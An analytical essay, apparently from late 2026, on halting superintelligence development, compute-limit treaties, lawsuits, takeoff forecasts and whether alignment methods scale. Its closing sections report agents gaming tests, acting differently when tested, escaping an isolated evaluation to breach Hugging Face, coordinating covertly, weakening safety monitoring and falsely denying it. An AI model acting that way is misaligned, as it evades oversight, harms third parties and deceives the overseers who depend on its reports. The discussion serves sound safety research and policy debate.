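In their 2025 book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, explains why MIRI's governance team thinks developers are not on track to prevent this.

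Automated training adjusts up to trillions of numbers until an AI system performs well. Developers don't write the system's aims into it, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it would act in situations unlike its training. Developers also haven't solved easier problems, such as stopping users from talking models into breaking their rules or stopping models from cheating on tasks. But Anthropic's plan of repeated audits and retraining depends on developers being able to find and correct bad aims in systems at about the level of human experts.

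People may get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, because a misaligned one might kill them to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. MIRI expects the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so strong that people couldn't recover from a failure, so success with weaker systems would be little evidence of success with stronger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this premise because they think AI systems have only the power that people give them and that society can build defences against the systems' mistakes. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may be ready first.

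The plans for using a company's lead depend on AI systems doing much of the alignment research. MIRI argues that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones are more dangerous to build. The systems would also have to be aligned already, or do useful work under safeguards despite being misaligned. Soares expects people working with AI on alignment to converge on wrong answers. In remarks that thezvi reproduces, Soares says that the honest answer is probably to "back off" and that people would be unlikely to listen.

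A calculation shows how this could happen even if the AI systems weren't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose that 5% of the alignment methods they propose would work on a superintelligence, and that human reviewers accept 90% of the sound methods and 20% of the flawed ones. The share of accepted methods that are sound is then:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%

If reviewers accepted only 1% of the flawed methods, the share would rise to about 83%. The numbers are invented, but much of the dispute is about how well people can check work they couldn't have done themselves. Greenblatt and Larsen think careful testing could make AI's help good enough to be worth the risk, at least when the alternative is a more reckless developer.

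Other opponents accept that superintelligence is dangerous but doubt that every country would stop. Those who want a US national project usually think China would carry on and that someone will find a way to control superintelligence before it is built. According to Semafor, many accelerationists dismiss the notion that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

Scher and colleagues on the governance team argue that a halt would be justified even if the chance of extinction were only 10%, since governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent far smaller and less likely disasters. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at everything. This argument is harder to reject than the book's, because even someone who expects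 alignment to succeed might accept it. But at 10%, the case depends much more on what people would lose from a halt and whether it would last.

### From an off switch to a moratorium

MIRI proposes that governments first build an off switch, the ability to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere, and use it only when they decide that a halt is necessary. Building it could take years, but countries could start without agreeing that they will ever need it. Barnett and Scher point out that people who aren't worried about alignment might still want it as protection against terrorism or a sudden shift in the balance of power.

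A disaster that governments recognised as a warning of something worse could trigger the halt. MIRI suggests that countries would begin with a short pause to deal with the immediate danger and use that time to set up a lasting moratorium. The United States could pause alone if it were confident that other countries' AI did not yet pose a threat, and use that pause as leverage for a global one. MIRI considers an international pause safer and easier to win political support for. It also warns that a catastrophe might come without a smaller disaster first, so governments might have to act without that warning.

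The two stages make the plan easier to accept, but waiting between them is risky. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. They say governments would also need both kinds of control for AI that can do much of the work of AI research. Agents at frontier companies already do parts of that research, so a treaty signed today might need these more invasive controls from the start.

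### Limits on training

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. The team thinks nearly every country would join if these two led, partly for security and access to AI infrastructure. It also thinks economic sanctions might persuade some of the rest. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

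The treaty would limit the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in a training run. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, countries would ban training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and inspectors would monitor the work.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train without approval or monitoring.

Developers have already trained models above the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training compute produces a dangerous system, and because better methods will produce more capable systems with the same amount. Governments could change the limits during negotiations or later.

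No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, a small laboratory with 16 of them could secretly pass the lower threshold in about two weeks, but would need about four years to pass the upper one.

Inspectors would find and monitor existing chips much as in *AI 2040*, through physical access at first and later with tamper-resistant equipment on the chips. They would check whether data centres were running existing models or training new ones. Better equipment would let companies use more of their chips for permitted work with fewer inspections.

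### Restrictions on research

The draft would also restrict research into better AI algorithms and any research that might defeat the inspections. Scher and colleagues say they don't like this part of their proposal, but they think a limit on computing power would fail without it. By the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, the treaty would have to lower the 16-chip limit by a factor of 27, to less than one chip, to give the same protection, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers.

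Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer design cut the number of operations about sevenfold, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump could weaken the treaty with little warning. An approach other than deep learning, the method behind all current frontier models, might need so much less computing power that the treaty's limits would not restrict it.

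Scher and colleagues think a ban on this research could be enforced because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. Restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research are a precedent, but AI methods spread more easily and have many more ordinary uses.

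*AI 2040* takes almost the opposite approach to the draft treaty. It makes companies publish their research, which lets outsiders spot a dangerous breakthrough, whereas the treaty tries to prevent one.

### Enforcement, permitted uses and the end of the halt

Member countries would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If they found someone working towards superintelligence, they would first try diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the work by other means. The wording seems broad enough to cover sabotage and military strikes. Such action against a country with nuclear weapons could be extremely dangerous, which is one reason the treaty depends so much on the major powers joining.

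People could keep using today's AI systems, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars. MIRI expects narrow AI to continue helping with biology and medicine.

The halt would last until development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for ending it include years of proven success in alignment research, expert agreement that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. A single project under worldwide monitoring could then continue cautiously. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that allows for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

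Critics worry that chip registers, inspections and lists of researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but consider the present course worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave one to ten people in control. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, sharing them among several countries and making their use transparent. MIRI adds that a bad political order would be more likely to become locked in if the halt came after one country had won a decisive advantage.

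### Plan S and the chip supply chain

According to thezvi, *AI 2040* is sympathetic to Plan S, its version of a halt, but doesn't recommend it, on the grounds that the agreement would be unstable and hard to win support for. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised *AI 2040* as arguing that people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't stave it off.

A halt requires each new government to uphold restrictions its predecessors agreed to, while voters see few new benefits from AI. *AI 2040* instead gives people a reason to keep supporting the deal through better models and a growing dividend. The draft treaty addresses the problem by building up in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and trust between countries. Scher and colleagues also expect leaders to act once they understand the risks. The staged approach seems more promising than relying on that understanding,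 because many officials already know the arguments and still favour a race.

The writers also worry that a hidden project would matter more during a halt than under the *AI 2040* deal, where it would gain little. With 100,000 advanced chips, it could pull ahead of the rest of the world. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could reach the treaty's upper limit in under six hours and about 1,600 times that limit in a year. One of the writers imagined such a project in 2040, only a few years from automating AI research, while negotiations over how to restart AI development dragged on. He didn't think it was obvious which plan would handle this better.

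Several readers of *AI 2040* proposed dismantling the chip supply chain. One version would destroy many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that print their circuits, and disperse the teams that know how to build those machines. Governments would then only need to watch for new advanced chip factories, which are much easier to find than forbidden research. A milder version would stop production of the printing machines and let the existing chips wear out. The *AI 2040* writer who raised the worry about a hidden project thought dismantling might be at least as good as the team's own plan, but wasn't sure.

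| | *AI 2040* deal | Draft treaty | Dismantled supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Allowed in steps, followed by a pause | Banned above the upper training limit | Hard to train for lack of chips |
| Existing AI chips | In monitored sites | In monitored sites | Destroyed or left to wear out |
| New AI chips | Allowed and tracked | Allowed and tracked | No advanced chips |
| AI research | Public | Restricted | Depends on the version |

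The main advantage of dismantling chips and factories is that other countries would have more time to react to a violation. Under the draft treaty, a country would keep its data centres, so if it broke the treaty it could start a large training run quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country without chips or factories might need a decade or more to build the equipment for such a run. They let countries keep the chips in their draft because people could go on using existing AI, and because they thought governments would be more likely to sign.

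Dismantling AI chips would not remove the need to restrict research. Destroying 99% of the world's AI chips would cut AI computing power a hundredfold, but if algorithms kept getting three times more efficient each year, they would make up for the loss in a little over four years. Research would probably slow with so few chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

### How a slowdown could lead to a halt

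Soares called the *AI 2040* scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen. He doesn't consider attempting its deal completely fatal, because people might heed the warning signs and stop in time if they were especially competent and lucky. He thinks evidence from the attempt might persuade leaders to switch to Plan S.

This hope is somewhat at odds with his view that AI help would lead people to wrong answers, because people would also have to interpret the evidence correctly. The hope is more plausible when the evidence needs little interpretation. Officials could see the danger without trusting an AI system's explanation if a model escaped from tight containment, or if several promising alignment methods failed on systems that developers had deliberately misaligned.

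A slowdown would also make a halt technically easier, because inspectors would already know where most chips were and the two governments would have experience enforcing a common limit. But even if existing systems kept running, governments would have to tell voters used to the deal's growing dividends not to expect further increases.

### Petitions and lawsuits

In October 2025, researchers and public figures launched a statement, since signed by tens of thousands of people, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in". A well-known 2023 statement had only called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The 2025 statement is much more specific, but it leaves open who would decide whether either condition had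 been met. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement partly to show what such a ban could look like in practice.

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court. Irreplaceable Education Fund filed its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the request more narrowly, as a bar on more capable systems and on AI systems that independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

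The plaintiffs argue that the companies' work is a public nuisance because it endangers public health and interferes with people's use of property such as computer systems. They cite the year's incidents, including the July attack on another company by OpenAI agents and the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. They also cite the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement in a November filing for its stock market flotation that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

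If the plaintiffs won, the order would bind five American developers but none in China, so the result would resemble a national slowdown more than MIRI's treaty. Other cases could have a similar effect on OpenAI alone. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Florida asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October, eight states asked courts to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Nobody can reliably ensure this yet, so a strict order could stop that work indefinitely.

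Another lawsuit, by contrast, gives companies a reason to avoid stopping together voluntarily, whether or not it succeeds. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September on a claim that the four companies had broken the law by agreeing to slow AI development. A treaty written into national law would largely remove the legal risk, because the companies would be following a government's rule instead of their own agreement.

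## How fast AI improves once it does AI research

Every scenario so far takes time. Governments have to negotiate a treaty and train its inspectors, and a company that pauses needs a lead over its competitors. If AI goes from automating coding to surpassing every human researcher in six months, as in *AI 2027*, people will have to rely on the laws, security and safety tests they already have. If the same change takes ten years, several presidents could try different policies, and even MIRI's off switch might be ready in time.

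### The feedback loop

When AI does the research, each model helps build a better one sooner. But improvements get harder to find, because researchers make the easy ones first. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software becomes twice as good when it can do the same work on half the chips, which lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. If one such doubling took *T* months, made research *g* times faster and left the next doubling needing *k* times as much work, the next one takes:

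T′ = T × k ÷ g

Progress accelerates if *k* is smaller than *g* and slows if *k* is larger. In the table, the first doubling always takes six months, and the values of *g* and *k* are invented.

| Case | *g* | *k* | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements get slightly harder to find | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 months | 17 months |
| Difficulty and speed rise equally | 2 | 2 | 6 months | 30 months |
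| Improvements get much harder to find | 2 | 3 | 30 months | 79 months |
| Slightly harder, with too few chips for experiments | 1.3 | 1.4 | 8 months | 35 months |

In the first case, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 20 months, so it can only describe the early part of an explosion. In the last case, improvements are as easy to find as in the first, but progress slows because extra researchers help less when they share the same chips. People who agree on how hard new ideas are to find can therefore still disagree about whether an explosion will happen.

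### Faster coding and faster research

Much of the evidence concerns coding, which is only part of research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, estimated that AI sped up their coding about fourfold on average. If a researcher spends 40% of the week coding, a fourfold speed-up cuts that to 10%. The same work then takes 70% of a week, so the researcher is about 1.4 times as productive. If progress rises only with the square root of labour because the number of chips hasn't changed, research as a whole goes about 1.2 times as fast.

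The fourfold figure may be too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought these were too low because developers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo settled on a twofold speed-up.

OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between activity and progress. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that by September, the company's agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI didn't expect overall progress to keep up with its measures of activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.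 People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

Agents' abilities are also uneven. In OpenAI's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

### Limits set by chips, experiments and data

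If a company goes from 1,000 automated researchers to 10,000 on the same chips, each has a tenth as much compute for experiments. Better researchers can choose more promising experiments and stop bad ones early, but they still have to wait for a large training run to finish. In August, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to account for the need to train a new AI model before benefiting from most software improvements. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

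In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson raises the possibility that some improved methods work only in larger training runs (Davidson, 2026). If much of the past progress in algorithms came from such methods, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would eventually run out of improvements to find.

Data may also limit progress, because AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo called this the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier. He thinks it matters less for AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data. That is convincing for tasks a computer can score, such as making a program run faster, but less so for choosing a research direction, since it can take months to find out whether the choice was good.

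### METR's time horizons

METR measures progress by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then giving the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a 27-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people 27 hours much sooner than they would.

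Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. The best public models have reached time horizons of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

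Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they remain weaker at these. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require the kind of judgement that a research leader needs.

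Agents' abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Strong models pass nearly all of these, so their scores depend on a handful of long tasks. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

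Ajeya Cotra of METR has forecast both too low and too high. In January 2026, she expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she considered this much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, although it comes from new tasks and covers only public models.

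### Extending the trend to a year of work

A working year is about 2,000 hours. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the time needed to reach a one-year horizon at the current rate is:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) × 3.6 months ≈ 22 months

That gives a date in autumn 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would be mid-2030.

An error in the starting time horizon would matter much less than an error in its growth rate. Uncertainty about how long tasks take people may have inflated estimates of the best models' horizons, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) mentions a possible correction of about 30%. That correction would delay the one-year horizon by less than two months.

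The rate of growth could well change. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies used a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. A company can increase its reinforcement learning compute fiftyfold by raising this share from 1% to 50%, but afterwards that compute can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute. The slowdown hadn't shown up in METR's data by November. Growth could also speed up if agents make research faster.

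Even if the trend holds, a one-year horizon might not mean that AI can replace a research team. The tasks used to measure the horizon have clear goals and checkable answers, while researchers often have to work out what the goal should be. Lifland and colleagues doubt that anyone can say what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

### The AI Futures Model

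The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) forecasts a series of milestones. The first is the *Automated Coder*, an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. With a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The last milestone is superintelligence.

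The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model for *AI 2027*, largely because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. Each update in 2026 then moved the forecasts earlier.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
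| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

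In August the team added forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. In the simplest version of the coding method, the amount by which the speed-up exceeds one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo started from a twofold speed-up and assumed that this excess doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder would give a twentyfold speed-up. The excess therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median was about six months earlier.

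These medians are very uncertain. Lifland's August forecast gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that one setting in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

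### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. They compared measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores and revenue, with their values in the scenario, and estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario would take roughly a year and a half.

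Revenue grew faster than predicted. The predictions of how much AI would speed up research were inaccurate, partly because they started from too high an estimate for early 2025. The race between American companies was closer than in the story: the leader was up to two months ahead, instead of three to nine.

In the scenario, AI automates coding in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, automation would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028. In August, the team raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%, which puts the date between mid-2027 and early 2028.

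The writers graded their own work, but 65% is a good score for such a specific forecast, and they published it even though it showed they had predicted faster progress than occurred. The score is little evidence for or against the most disputed part of *AI 2027*, the jump from fourfold to fiftyfold progress, because the graded year came before AI was predicted to speed up research very much.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

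The November forecasts moved mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and model performance and let it interview staff. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and observed no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

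Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from the report that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under the square-root rule used earlier, staff would have to be almost three times as productive to produce that speedup. All the writers now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. In August, Kokotajlo had expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest of them, with a 50% chance before 2029.

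Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The February date comes from running the AI Futures Model many times and keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up. But even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Because the model gave such a low probability to what happened, it is a weak guide to the following year, and the team has not worked out exactly where it went wrong.

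Much also depends on which value in METR's range is correct. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of a little over 1.2. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, so it would give little reason to revise a forecast.

### Whether automation leads to an explosion

AI could automate AI research soon without setting off an intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks the METR report is strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

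He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The evidence for the first stage is now much stronger than he had thought. The speed-up at Anthropic is evidence for the second stage and against some economists' view that extra labour achieves little without more chips, although a chip shortage could still slow progress later. The evidence for the third stage is only slightly stronger, since part of the recent speed-up came from new methods, such as reinforcement learning, that made progress easier. He concludes that it "could go either way".

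In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of an explosion driven by software alone. They gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The smaller explosion would leave governments very little time, though it would be far slower than the fiftyfold pace of *AI 2027*. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and he doubts that society could handle that.

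### Evidence for a slower pace

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), technology writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters rely too much on tidy tests. He compares results from METR's tests with OpenAI's and Google's figures on real research tasks inside the companies. For the same models at 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

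A constant 33-fold gap would delay any horizon by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. If he is right, the delay will grow too. OpenAI's internal horizon is the best evidence against the 2027 dates, because it comes from the work that AI would have to automate.

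Naam's critics reply that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which would make its horizon look short. Anthropic may also be well ahead of OpenAI and Google, but nobody can test that properly while Anthropic keeps its most important data secret.

Progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to the rest of research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily reward correct answers. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so a claim that progress has doubled in speed depends partly on the scale. Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress, accepts that public models' results alone could be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos. The case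 for a lasting acceleration depends on Anthropic's internal models.

METR's simpler model, with eight settings to the AI Futures Model's 33, predicted in February 2026 that AI would do 99% of AI research and development around 2032. That was before the Anthropic assessment, so an updated prediction might be earlier.

### What to look for in 2027

If the feedback loop is strong, a repeat of the Anthropic assessment should find progress well above twice the old rate, even if the company's chip supply grows no faster than before. If agents do more and more of the work but progress stays near twice the old rate, a shortage of compute or increasingly difficult research is probably limiting it.

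Measuring OpenAI's and Google's internal time horizons would test Naam's argument directly. If those horizons began doubling about every four months, the gap he describes would stop growing. Tests of agents' judgement matter too, because a company still needs human researchers if its agents choose poor experiments. An AI-designed evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use would be a small but telling sign of good judgement.

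Controlled experiments could replace some of the staff surveys. On November 30, METR described a pilot in which it randomly gave people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and eight working hours to make the same training program run faster. Larger trials could show how much each new model speeds up research, although an eight-hour task reveals little about choosing what to study.

The clearest test of the AI Futures Project's latest forecast will be whether companies still need their best human researchers at the end of 2027 to choose directions and catch errors that agents miss. If they do, the forecast will have been too early. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher that works under human supervision is March 2028. A deliberate slowdown would make the test harder to interpret, because the forecast assumes that companies go as fast as they can.

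## Whether today's good behaviour lasts in stronger systems

If AI systems surpass the best human researchers in 2027, companies will have to keep them under control with roughly the methods they have now. Those methods work fairly well on today's systems, which mostly do what people ask. Researchers disagree about whether the systems do this because they have aims that will carry over to stronger successors, or only because people can still supervise them.

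### The case for fixing failures as they appear

Anthropic made the fullest argument for optimism in a 2025 essay on its plan to audit and retrain models repeatedly. By then, companies had deployed their models widely without finding any deep conflict between the models' behaviour and their developers' intentions. When models misbehaved, the cause was generally an understandable mistake in training, such as a badly designed scoring rule. Anthropic expected the first systems with the abilities of human experts to differ from existing models more in degree than in kind, so similar methods should be able to align them.

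It also argued that a misaligned system of this kind would find it hard to hide from half a dozen different checks. The system would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal activity that researchers can read, even while they altered its inputs and internal states to provoke it. It would also have to tell real opportunities to do harm from many staged ones, and do all this without being much more capable than the people checking samples of its work.

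A system that passed could then help align its successor. OpenAI started a team in 2023 to work out how to align superintelligence by mid-2027, its co-leader Jan Leike said in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). The company disbanded the team within a year, and according to Pachocki the problem was still unsolved in September 2026.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its nonprofit board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can. He thinks this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover up their actions.

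Suppose a company scores a coding agent by whether its program passes a set of tests. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, whether the agent fixed the program or altered the tests. Getting a high score without doing the intended job is called *reward gaming*. If the company notices and improves the scoring, training stops strengthening that trick but still strengthens any trick the new scoring misses. After enough training, the agent may aim for a high score rather than a working program.

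A weak agent that aims for a high score would mostly behave well, because doing the job is usually the easiest way to get one. A much stronger agent with the same aim might score higher by seizing the computers that calculate the score and stopping people from taking them back. People could have watched weaker versions behave well for years without any warning of this.

Tests may not give a warning either. Christiano said in a lecture in Toronto in November that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The news site AIAIAI.FYI lists a report that OpenAI has found the same tendency growing in its newer models.

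Daniel Kokotajlo gave a similar answer in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox. Asked why OpenAI couldn't simply learn from the attack on Hugging Face and keep fixing problems as they arose, he said that developers have no fast, reliable way to see every fault and can't safely test for some catastrophic ones. He also expects several changes of method on the way to superintelligence, with many training runs in between. A fix that works on this year's models might therefore not work on models trained differently.

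Christiano's estimates of the danger rose quickly. In his September statement, he put the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He said then that these numbers were a personal judgement, not the result of a precise model. By mid-November he was telling Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the one-year risk was closer to 10% than to 1%, and considerably higher if developers went at full speed without precautions. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him calling a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Because of that condition, the coin flip isn't directly comparable with the 15%. The two one-year figures are closer in meaning.

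He concluded that companies should stop training larger and smarter models until they have the means to slow down safely later. But he doesn't reject trial and error altogether. According to Patel, he expects repairing faulty rewards and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find the missing solution themselves.

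Anthropic also expected its plan to work only up to a point, so both sides think trial and error can work for a while but will eventually fail. They disagree about whether the last systems people can check will be trustworthy enough to align the next ones. The evidence from 2026 is relevant because it concerns some of the most capable systems people have tried to check.

### OpenAI's cases and the Hugging Face breach

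In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation left an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face systems. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that OpenAI had relaxed some of the models' usual restrictions to see what they could do. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described new evidence that the agents had communicated and cooperated covertly before the attack.

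Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought the behaviour might be a "benign" excess of persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

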